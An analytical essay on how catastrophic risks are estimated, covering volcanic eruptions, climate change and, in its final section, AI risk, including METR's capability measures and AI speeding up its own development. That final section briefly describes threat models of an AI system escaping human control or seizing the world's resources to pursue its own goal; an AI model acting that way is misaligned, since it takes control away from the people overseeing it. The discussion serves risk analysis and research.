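Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. The chance that a given threat causes human extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone.

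The geological record helps estimate only *c*. A super-eruption would almost certainly be a catastrophe, so its frequency is a good estimate of *c*. To estimate *c* for smaller eruptions, an analyst also needs to know what is nearby. The record can't show whether governments would share food, which affects *g*, or whether isolated groups of survivors could support themselves, which affects *e*.

The following example shows why the missing factors matter. Its numbers are illustrative except for 0.006, which is the chance of a super-eruption per century at Rougier and colleagues' rate.

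| | Chance of catastrophe per century (*c*) | Chance it becomes global (*g*) | Chance of global catastrophe (*c* × *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large eruptions | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Smaller eruptions near critical infrastructure | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

Smaller eruptions contribute twice as much risk as large ones in this example, even though each is 50 times less likely to become a global catastrophe. If *g* for smaller eruptions were below 0.005, large eruptions would contribute more. Nobody has estimated *g* for smaller eruptions, so it is unknown which size actually contributes more risk.

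The ranking also depends on the geological estimate of how often large eruptions occur. With Papale's rate, the figure for large eruptions falls from 0.003 to about 0.0006. At the top of Rougier and colleagues' range, it rises to almost 0.01 and overtakes the figure for smaller eruptions. Better dating of deposits could narrow this range, but it would not help estimate *g*.

The example also leaves out VEI 7 eruptions, which are larger than those in Mani and colleagues' argument but smaller than super-eruptions. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (2022) concludes that a magnitude 7 eruption would probably cause a global catastrophe by disrupting food production, infrastructure and communication. At Papale's rate, the chance of a VEI 7 eruption is 0.035 per century. Even if only one in five became a global catastrophe, they would contribute a probability of 0.007 per century, more than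 either row of the table. Tambora is a reason to use a lower fraction, since it caused famine but killed far less than 10% of humanity.

Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes shows how much depends on the other two factors. If the chance of a super-eruption in a century is 0.6%, his figure of one in 10,000 implies that about one in 60 super-eruptions would lead to an existential catastrophe. With Papale's rate, the proportion would be about one in 13.

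Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing how easily people could halve each factor, because halving any of them halves *p*. In their example of a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and very hard to reduce, so they would spend money on deflecting the asteroid and securing food supplies.

For a super-eruption, *c* is also hard to reduce because nobody can yet prevent one, but food reserves and warning systems could limit the harm. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an estimate that a global monitoring system would cost $370 million a year and bring benefits worth at least ten times as much. For smaller eruptions, spare cables and alternative suppliers could reduce *g*, possibly at much lower cost than protecting the world's food supply. An analyst who looks only at eruption rates would miss these options.

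### Existential vulnerabilities and exposures

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, go further than Mani and colleagues. They argue that a hazard which could destroy humanity by itself is enough for an existential catastrophe but isn't necessary. A minor shock might do it if society were already fragile. Liu and colleagues call these slower, less dramatic paths "boring apocalypses", and they sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise:

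| Origin | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological: part of being human on Earth | Needing constant supplies of food, water and air | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive or indirect: a failure to act, or a side effect | No supervolcano warning system | Overfishing |
| Active or direct: a result of what people do | Centralised power grids, reliance on a few staple crops | Deforestation |
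| Intentional: kept for a purpose | Software flaws that intelligence services keep secret | Nuclear weapons kept for deterrence |

Liu and colleagues further divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. A government can't change people's need for food, but it can fund ways to produce food after an eruption dims the sun. Liu and colleagues list the lack of such funding as a passive institutional vulnerability.

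The categories help identify risk factors that a list of hazards would miss, but they overlap. Liu and colleagues class national power grids as vulnerabilities and the internet as an exposure, although a failure of either could spread in a similar way. Liu and colleagues also give no probabilities, so the categories don't show which vulnerabilities matter most.

Their claim about minor shocks relies partly on historical accounts of collapse. They quote the historian Niall Ferguson's comparison of civilisation to a sandcastle that a single grain can bring down. Papale uses a sand pile to explain eruption sizes and points out that the vast majority of its avalanches are small. Ferguson's comparison makes it plausible that a minor shock could have enormous effects, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

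### Which regions would cope best

Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed what researchers know about vulnerability and resilience in different parts of the world. They searched for papers on resilience to global catastrophes and kept 75 of the 3,200 results. Specialists then added 77 more, because much relevant work, including research on volcanoes, doesn't mention global catastrophic risk. The review covers three kinds of catastrophe:

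| Catastrophe | Features that help | Countries that fit well |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of sunlight after an eruption, nuclear war or asteroid impact | Southern location, plentiful food, varied climates, long growing season | Australia, then Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand |
| Loss of infrastructure | Protected power grid, local supplies, farming that needs few chemicals | Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay |
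| Pandemic | Good healthcare, borders that are easy to close, public trust | Australia, New Zealand, the Scandinavian countries, Canada, Switzerland |

Good government, low inequality and decentralisation help in all three cases. Other features involve trade-offs. An island can close its borders in a pandemic, but it may have active volcanoes and may struggle if trade stops. The reviewers conclude that no country is safe from every catastrophe, and that even Australia would need to keep trading.

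For volcanoes, the review identifies Southeast Asia, the Mediterranean and the Pacific Northwest as the regions in most danger. It also describes the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption, the most intense that modern instruments have recorded. The eruption cut Tonga's communication cables but did little damage elsewhere because it happened in the middle of the Pacific, far from globally important infrastructure. This supports Mani and colleagues' argument about location. The review's discussion of pinch points is weaker support because Mani is one of its authors.

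The reviewers found that the vulnerability of these regions to large eruptions is "largely unstudied", although other researchers have ranked the risk from Latin American volcanoes. Little is known about how the effects of a super-eruption would differ between regions. Most of the world's volcanoes are unmonitored, and more than 90% of eruptions above VEI 6 follow a gap of over a century, so few countries have recent experience to learn from. The literature also rarely covers resilience to large cyberattacks or to electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons.

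The list of countries partly reflects which ones researchers have studied. Jehn and colleagues counted how often papers named a country as resilient and added their own inferences. They acknowledge that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and say that other countries may be just as resilient. They considered combining the features into a single score for each country, but found no evidence for how much weight to give low inequality compared with, say, domestic fertiliser production.

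During the COVID-19 pandemic, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere, even though they generally scored worse on the Global Health Security Index, which measures preparedness for outbreaks. The index was still a good predictor for non-islands, but it did not account for the advantage of being able to close a border.

### Catastrophe and extinction

Smaller eruptions may matter for global catastrophe and still contribute almost nothing to the risk of extinction. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a global catastrophe has a one in 100 chance of killing everyone if a super-eruption causes it, and a one in 1,000 chance if a smaller eruption does. Multiplying these chances by the earlier results gives an extinction risk per century of 0.00003 from super-eruptions and 0.000006 from smaller ones, so the risk from super-eruptions is now five times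 as large. For smaller eruptions to pose at least as much extinction risk, their *e* would have to be at least half that of super-eruptions.

It is probably much lower than that. A super-eruption could dim the sun over every continent, and crops would fail even on farms that trade with nobody. If an eruption instead cut cables and closed ports, farmers who use little fertiliser or machinery could go on growing food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a disaster has to reach isolated communities and people with years of stored food before it can cause extinction directly. Even super-eruptions may not do that. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) concludes that the chance of extinction from threats outside human control is extremely low.

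Smaller eruptions could still raise the risk indirectly by leaving people less able to cope with another disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this kind of risk to the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, where congestion forced them to taxi on the runway, and two collided. Similarly, an eruption that cut communications during a pandemic could delay the response.

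The size of this effect depends on how long the damage lasts. If a separate global threat had a 1% chance of arising each year, it would have about a 0.13% chance of arising during a 49-day cable outage and about a 5% chance during five years without Taiwan's chip factories. Liu and colleagues could reply that the two events may be linked, because losing the factories might itself cause a war. That would make smaller eruptions more important, but nobody has estimated how likely such a war is.

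## Climate change: which levels of warming and which harms are studied

Researchers have far more data on climate change than on large eruptions. Thermometer records go back to the 19th century, ice and sediment preserve traces of much older climates, and scientists can test climate models against both. If researchers neglected worst cases mainly for lack of data, the worst cases of climate change should be among the best studied. Some critics say they are not, while other researchers think catastrophic scenarios already get too much attention.

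### Current projections

Two organisations updated their projections of warming by 2100 in late 2026. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) released its projections in October (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that follows governments' climate policies, presented its own on 12 November (Deutschlandfunk, *Weltklimakonferenz*, 2026; Common Dreams, *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31*, 2026). These projections and all levels of warming below are in degrees Celsius above pre-industrial temperatures.

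| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Governments meet their pledges for the next decade | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Governments also meet their long-term targets | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Governments carry out everything they have announced | No figure | 1.9 |

UNEP lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1 to 2.8 degrees in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* and kept that figure in 2026. Climate Action Tracker raised its projection from 2.6 to 2.7 degrees.

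The climate may respond more or less strongly than these central estimates assume. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, estimates it at 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. If warming by 2100 were proportional to sensitivity, UNEP's 2.8 degrees would become about 2.3 to 3.7. This is a rough guide, because the oceans delay part of the warming.

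*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines extreme climate change as warming of 3 degrees or more by 2100. Current policies would bring warming close to that level, and a climate sensitivity slightly above the best estimate could push it past 3 degrees.

### Counting temperatures in IPCC reports

In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) examined whether researchers concentrate on the most likely levels of warming. They counted how often each temperature in degrees Celsius appears in the IPCC's three main reports of 2013 and 2014 and its special reports up to 2020. They then compared the counts with probabilities from a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who estimated the chance of each level of warming at a given concentration of greenhouse gases. They made this comparison for 550 parts per million, roughly where the policies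 stated in 2020 would have led, and for 700, which many scenarios exceed by 2100.

More than half of all mentions of warming levels are of 1.5 degrees. At 700 parts per million, warming of at least 3 degrees has about a two-thirds chance of occurring but accounts for just over 10% of mentions. Warming of at least 6 degrees has a 10% chance but accounts for less than 1%.

Even these counts overstate the coverage of high warming, because the search picked up temperatures of any kind. The 2014 report on impacts mentions 8 degrees three times, but one mention is about local warming in the Arctic and another is about the best temperature for salmon. Jehn and colleagues checked the mentions of 5 to 10 degrees and found that the share referring to a change in global temperature ranged from none at 10 degrees to 57% at 7 degrees.

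In 2022 Jehn's team extended the count to all six IPCC assessments. The first four gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2 degrees. In the sixth, only 14% of mentions were of warming above 2 degrees, while 49% were of 1.5 degrees alone. Leaving out the special report on 1.5 degrees, which governments had requested, lowered that 49% share only to 45%.

The size of the mismatch in the 2021 study depends on the assumptions. Wagner and Weitzman's probabilities are for eventual warming, which may take centuries, whereas many climate studies stop at 2100. Jehn and colleagues found that mentions and probabilities roughly matched at 550 parts per million if they left out the special report. Many mentions of 1.5 and 2 degrees probably just state the 2015 Paris Agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2 degrees and aiming for 1.5.

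Counting scenarios instead of temperatures gives nearly the opposite result. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, found that about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's two most recent reports on impacts were of RCP8.5 or its successor. These scenarios assume very high emissions and lead to more than 4 degrees of warming by 2100. Burgess and colleagues note that many experts now consider them implausible. A search for temperatures would miss a paper on wheat yields under RCP8.5 if it never mentions 4 degrees, even though it is a study of high warming.

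In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues answered that a scenario describes emissions, and that each scenario could lead to a range of temperatures. High warming could also follow from lower emissions if the Earth responded strongly or emissions continued for longer. They added that mentioning a high-emissions scenario is not the same as assessing catastrophe.

Both sides seem partly right. The scenario count shows that scientists study the physical effects of high warming quite often, so the 2021 paper's description of warming above 3 degrees as "severely neglected" is too strong. But an estimate of wheat yields doesn't cover what governments would do about a bad harvest, and neither count shows how often researchers go on to study such responses.

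Measurability doesn't easily explain the focus on 1.5 and 2 degrees either, because a climate model can simulate 4 degrees of warming as readily as 1.5. Diplomats chose the lower figures as targets, and Jehn and colleagues think researchers focused on them mainly to meet policymakers' demands. They also suggest that climate scientists understate their conclusions because well-funded campaigns have accused them of alarmism.

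### How economists turn warming into lost output

A damage function is a formula for the share of world output lost at each level of warming. One of the best known comes from DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus. In the 2016 version, the share lost at *T* degrees is

0.00236 × *T*²

so doubling the warming quadruples the loss. In 2012 Weitzman proposed a function that rises more steeply at high temperatures:

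1 − 1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)² + (*T*/6.081)^6.754)

They imply these losses:

| Warming | Nordhaus | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 degrees | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 6 degrees | 8.5% | 50% |

The two damage functions nearly agree at 2 degrees of warming, but at 6 degrees Weitzman's gives a loss about six times as large as Nordhaus's. Weitzman chose the last term of his function so that the loss would reach half of output at 6 degrees, a figure based on his own judgement. Nordhaus had no observations of such warming either, and extrapolated from studies of much smaller changes. Data on today's economy cannot show which function is right.

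Economists build damage functions mainly by adding up estimates for sectors such as farming, coastal property, energy and health, or by studying how economic output has varied with the weather. The sector method leaves out conflict, displacement, state failure and simultaneous crop failures unless someone has estimated their cost, which few have tried to do. The output method includes the cost of any conflicts that the weather caused, but it can't show what would happen in a climate hotter than any in the data.

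Nordhaus knew that his sectors were incomplete, so he added 25% to the total for harms he couldn't quantify. At 6 degrees, this gives about 6.8% of output for the quantified harms and 1.7% for everything else, including any wars and failed states. This is a fairly clear case of measurability bias, because the allowance stays at a quarter of the quantified harms even though the cost of a war need not be related to the cost of lost crops.

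Many models also start from assumed economic growth that doesn't depend on the climate, then subtract the damage from warming. If income per person would otherwise double by 2100, people would still be 83% richer than today at 6 degrees of warming under Nordhaus's damage function, but no richer under Weitzman's. Burgess and colleagues rely on estimates of this kind, citing losses of about 2% to 15% of world output in 2100 for 2.1 to 3.5 degrees of warming, which they consider a more plausible range. They expect most countries to be much richer than today despite these losses. Kemp and colleagues call relying on such models poor risk management, and compare climate policy to buying insurance.

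Researchers can quantify some of the omitted harms. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four regions that dominate the world's maize supply. It estimated a 7% annual chance of production losses above 10% with 2 degrees of warming, and an 86% chance with 4 degrees. If the years are independent, a 7% annual chance means about a 52% chance of at least one such year in a decade. The study doesn't estimate how many people would go hungry, which would also depend on grain stocks, trade and how well farmers had adapted.

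Omitting a risk from an economic model can change the policy conclusion. Economists who added tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly) to their models got widely varying results. Kemp and colleagues report that in one case the best carbon price rose eightfold.

A dispute in 2025 showed that estimates based on a lot of data can also be fragile. In 2024, Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues in Potsdam published a study in *Nature* of economic output in more than 1,600 regions. They projected that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, compared with a world without further warming. With very high emissions, the loss would reach about 62% by 2100. In August 2025, other economists showed that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had strongly affected the results. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for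 2100 fell to about 23%. The Potsdam researchers corrected the data and changed their method. Their estimate of the mid-century loss fell only to 17%, but *Nature* retracted the paper in December. A network of central banks had already used the original damage estimates in its scenarios for testing banks.

Economists also disagree about whether to estimate damage from changes in global temperature or in each country's own. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig used global temperature because it is more closely related to extreme weather. In a 2024 working paper, they estimated that one degree of global warming lowers world output by 12%, about 50 times the loss in Nordhaus's function. The world has already warmed by more than one degree, but the data have not settled how much damage even that much warming does.

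### The "Climate Endgame" agenda

*Climate Endgame* asks whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. Kemp and colleagues call this a "dangerously underexplored topic" and propose four lines of research:

1. How extreme could the climate become in the long run, and could it cause a mass extinction?
2. How could climate change kill or sicken very large numbers of people?
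3. Which weaknesses in society would let the damage spread, for instance through war, political instability or a financial crisis?
4. How can researchers combine this evidence with evidence on other global dangers?

The third question is about vulnerability and response. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate, of which only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or systemic risk. They give several reasons for such gaps, including the Paris targets and a scientific culture that avoids drama. They also say that complex risk assessments are more realistic but harder to do, so measurability bias is at least part of their explanation.

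Their own attempt to combine hazard and vulnerability shows the difficulty. They mapped where the average annual temperature would exceed 29 degrees around 2070. About 30 million people live in such heat today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast, and the projection for 2070 is around two billion. They compared the map with an index of fragile states and found that the hottest regions overlap strikingly with the least stable countries.

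The index covers only present instability, and Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that it is a rough proxy. A country's stability could change greatly in 50 years. The projection also uses a scenario that Burgess and colleagues reject because it assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy in 2100. The map therefore identifies places that deserve study but doesn't predict which states will fail.

Kemp and colleagues suggest using expert interviews, scenarios, causal diagrams and models first built for financial crises to study how damage might spread. A researcher could add a shock to such a model and see which shortages or export bans follow. Kemp and colleagues also want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, a subject that none of its 14 special reports had covered.

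### Replies to "Climate Endgame"

Some published replies disputed that the subject was new. Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, pointed to decades of research on rare disasters, including accidents in complex systems and volcanoes. Kemp and colleagues, in *Reply to Kelman* (2022), agreed that this work was relevant but said that researchers rarely apply it to climate change and even more rarely to collapse or extinction. As with nuclear war, relevant knowledge from other fields may not reach the people who estimate existential risk.

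Other critics worried about the effects of discussing catastrophe. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, feared that the agenda would make climate change seem unsolvable and lead people to give up. Burgess and colleagues warned that fear can lead to harmful policies, citing the coerced abortions that followed warnings of overpopulation. They also cited an international survey in which 45% of young people said that thoughts of climate change affected their daily lives.

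Kemp and colleagues had already addressed this concern in *Climate Endgame*, noting that research on whether fear or hope motivates people better has given mixed results. Their preferred precedent is research on nuclear winter, which increased public concern in the 1980s and, in their view, helped disarmament. These examples are relevant to how to publish findings about catastrophe, but they don't show whether researchers have studied it enough.

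Kemp and colleagues also use a calculation to argue that moderate warming could lead to catastrophe. They divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of society and people's responses. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of disaster in at least one layer would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

The 5% result assumes that each layer has a 1% chance of failing and that one failure is enough for catastrophe. If at least two layers had to fail, the chance would drop to about 0.1%. Needing several failures seems more realistic in some cases, since high emissions would do little harm if the Earth responded weakly. But the layers affect one another, as Kemp and colleagues point out, and a severe drought can make a society more fragile. The calculation is a useful reminder that temperature is only part of the risk,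 but 5% isn't an estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

### Whether climate change is an existential risk

John Halstead argued in a 2022 report that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. He built several models of how it might do so and struggled to get the risk above one in 100,000. Ord's estimate is 100 times higher, though it also covers a collapse without recovery.

There are good reasons for a low estimate. Central projections put warming under current policies below 3 degrees, and even much greater warming would leave some regions cool enough for farming. Mammals also survived the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, when the planet was at least 10 degrees warmer than in pre-industrial times. But Kemp and colleagues warn that in the IPCC's worst scenarios, Eocene temperatures would return within about two centuries, giving people and other species far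 less time to adapt. They also note that all large, urban farming societies have developed in the stable climate of the last 12,000 years.

The speed of warming makes widespread famine and the loss of many species more plausible. But it's still hard to describe how warming alone would kill the last people in the coolest regions, so Halstead's conclusion about direct extinction seems sound.

*Climate Endgame* uses a broader test, defining an extinction threat as "a plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk". *Democratising Risk* proposed a similar question. Climate change could contribute by making war or disease more likely, or by weakening several systems until they fail together. It could also create what Kemp and colleagues call a latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, a country may cope with poor harvests in normal times but be unable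 to feed itself after a nuclear war.

An indirect contribution could be much larger than the direct risk. Suppose the total risk is one in six, as Ord thinks, and climate change is indirectly responsible for 1% of it. Its contribution would then be about one in 600, more than 160 times Halstead's upper figure for direct extinction. Nobody has measured this share, and if it were 0.001%, the contribution would be below Halstead's figure. Halstead's estimate and the *Climate Endgame* definition can both be right, because they concern different questions.

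Kemp and colleagues admit that the broader test's terms "plausible" and "significant" are ambiguous, so almost any serious problem might qualify. Contributions to risk also can't be added together. If a drought and a border dispute were both necessary for a nuclear war, preventing either would prevent the war, so an analyst could attribute the war's whole risk to each. A funder who accepts that climate change contributes to the risk of war still has to ask whether cutting emissions would reduce that risk more cheaply than diplomacy would.

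### Termination shock

*Democratising Risk* gives the example of solar geoengineering, in which aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them, while much of the carbon dioxide would remain in the air for centuries. If something stopped the spraying, the planet would warm rapidly, which is called termination shock.

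Suppose the particles were offsetting 2 degrees of warming and 1.5 of those degrees returned within ten years. The planet has recently been warming by about a quarter of a degree per decade, so this warming would be about six times as fast. Farmers would have little time to change crops, and many species could not move to cooler places.

Kemp and colleagues write that termination shock appears to be the greatest danger of this technology. The typical outcome of spraying may be better than the warming it prevents, but an analyst who compared only typical outcomes would miss that the worst outcome may be worse.

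A list that treats hazards separately will also tend to miss the warming that would follow if the spraying stopped. A war or a pandemic could stop it, and the warming would then strike people who were already struggling. Baum and two colleagues called this a "double catastrophe" in 2013. After a nuclear war, for example, people might survive a nuclear winter and then face rapid warming. Estimates for either nuclear war or climate change will usually leave out this combination.

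Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is less likely than people often assume. Governments would have strong reasons to keep spare aircraft and equipment in several countries, and they would have months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much. On this view, the shock would happen only if a disaster disabled, for a long time, every country able to spray. Such a disaster would already have killed a great many people, so the added warming would matter mainly for whether the survivors could recover. Climate models can estimate how fast temperatures would rise after spraying stopped, but they can't predict whether a government would restart it after a nuclear war.

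## Artificial intelligence: capability tests and gradual harms

Climate researchers can test their models against long records, but AI researchers have no past catastrophe to test anything against. AI still comes first in Ord's table, ranks above nuclear war in the tournament's extinction forecasts, and has the largest cluster of papers, so a lack of data hasn't kept researchers from studying AI as a hazard. The lack of data could still influence which AI risks they study and which parts of those risks they measure. For example, a company can score a model on a set of tasks, but there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have over their own economy or government.

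### What AI companies test

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for. These frameworks usually set thresholds, and the companies promise to add safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who can use a model, if the model reaches one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models six risks and identifies three as the basis of the companies' usual tests: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyberattacks, and a sudden loss of control over an AI system.

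A capability threshold describes only the hazard. In Chin's example of a biological attack, a company releases a tool for designing biological agents, and a malicious user designs an agent with it, then produces and releases the agent. Tests of the tool can show whether it helps with the design, but not how many people would misuse it or how well hospitals would cope. Companies have good reason to concentrate on the tool, since they control their models but not the hospitals. Treating the test result as a measure of the whole risk is the same mistake as treating an asteroid impact rate that way.

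Chin also classifies the six risks by features such as the number of AI systems or people involved and whether the path to harm is linear. A non-linear path has feedback loops or failures that spread. A second-order harm is a side effect of an earlier effect, as when an AI race causes tension that leads to war.

| Risk | Companies usually test for it | Agents | Path to harm | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
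| CBRN attack | Yes | One | Linear | First |
| Cyberattack | Yes | One | Linear | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Yes | One | Linear | First |
| Gradual loss of control | No | Many | Non-linear | First |
| Environmental damage | No | Variable | Linear | First |
| Geopolitical conflict | No | Variable | Non-linear | Second |

All three tested risks involve a single agent and a direct path to harm, which suits a test of one model. Measurability bias would produce this pattern, but it doesn't explain why companies leave out environmental damage, since electricity use and emissions are easy to measure. They may leave it out because it doesn't depend on what a model can do, or because they think it unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The classification is also partly a matter of judgement. Chin lists gradual loss of control as a first-order risk in the summary table but calls its order variable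 in the text.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply the disaster researchers' components of risk to AI. They multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as is usual, then divide the result by people's ability to cope. Alignment research reduces the hazard by making AI systems less likely to have harmful goals, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping models withstand attacks and unusual situations. Vulnerability here mostly means weaknesses in the model, and society's weaknesses fall under a fourth category, systemic safety.

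If people lost control of a powerful system, their ability to cope might be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk would then be limitless. A formula that gives every such risk an infinite value can't be used to rank them. More usefully, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that researchers who must show a direct link between their work and a particular failure will neglect indirect causes such as competitive pressure or a poor safety culture.

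### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces one of the best-known measures of general capability. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

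Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. So a long horizon doesn't mean a model is reliable enough to work unsupervised for that long.

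METR has been running out of sufficiently hard tasks. Most of its original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. METR (2026) released a larger set in January, but by May it considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had already reached that length. METR also measures some models late or not at all because its capacity is limited, according to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

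The units can mislead even below the ceiling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

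In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can check whether a program runs, but METR needed people to judge whether a test design was useful.

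Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on real research work. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. If he is right, this is a clear case of measurability bias, and it makes the hazard look larger than it is. But the companies' data may also be biased, because staff choose which tasks to give to AI.

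### How much AI speeds up its own development

Some thresholds concern AI's contribution to AI research. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, capabilities might improve too quickly for people to adapt their safeguards. On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much of this work AI systems were doing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees.

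The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, which reports its test results, had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

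In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark index is precise, but METR warned that it covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress.

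Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The company said the information could help other developers advance faster. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought, based on the report and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company had apparently crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). To reach her conclusion, she had to judge what "dramatic" means as well as estimate the speed.

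### Decisive and accumulative risk

Tests of single models are best suited to what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls decisive risk. This is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a goal of its own. Accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Her causal pathway for accumulative risk has four stages:

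1. Many AI systems cause local problems, each of them minor at first.
2. The problems spread through particular groups of connected institutions, such as banks and the companies that borrow from them.
3. Problems from different sources interact and make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, until a further shock causes a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, governments watch their citizens closely, and convincing fakes have made people distrust what they see and hear. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

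The scenario covers vulnerability and response much more fully than a capability test does. But a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier damage matters. A smaller trigger, of a kind people have survived before, would illustrate the hypothesis better. The two types of risk also overlap in the scenario, because companies' tests of cyber capability are relevant to its trigger.

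One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could become global, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

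Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects or predict how they would combine. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage because it makes the model more realistic. She proposes a network of organisations that would each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. She acknowledges that researchers still have to identify the warning signs and test their models against history and experiments. Until they do, it's hard to see what evidence would count against the hypothesis, even if it may be realistic.

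### Gradual disempowerment

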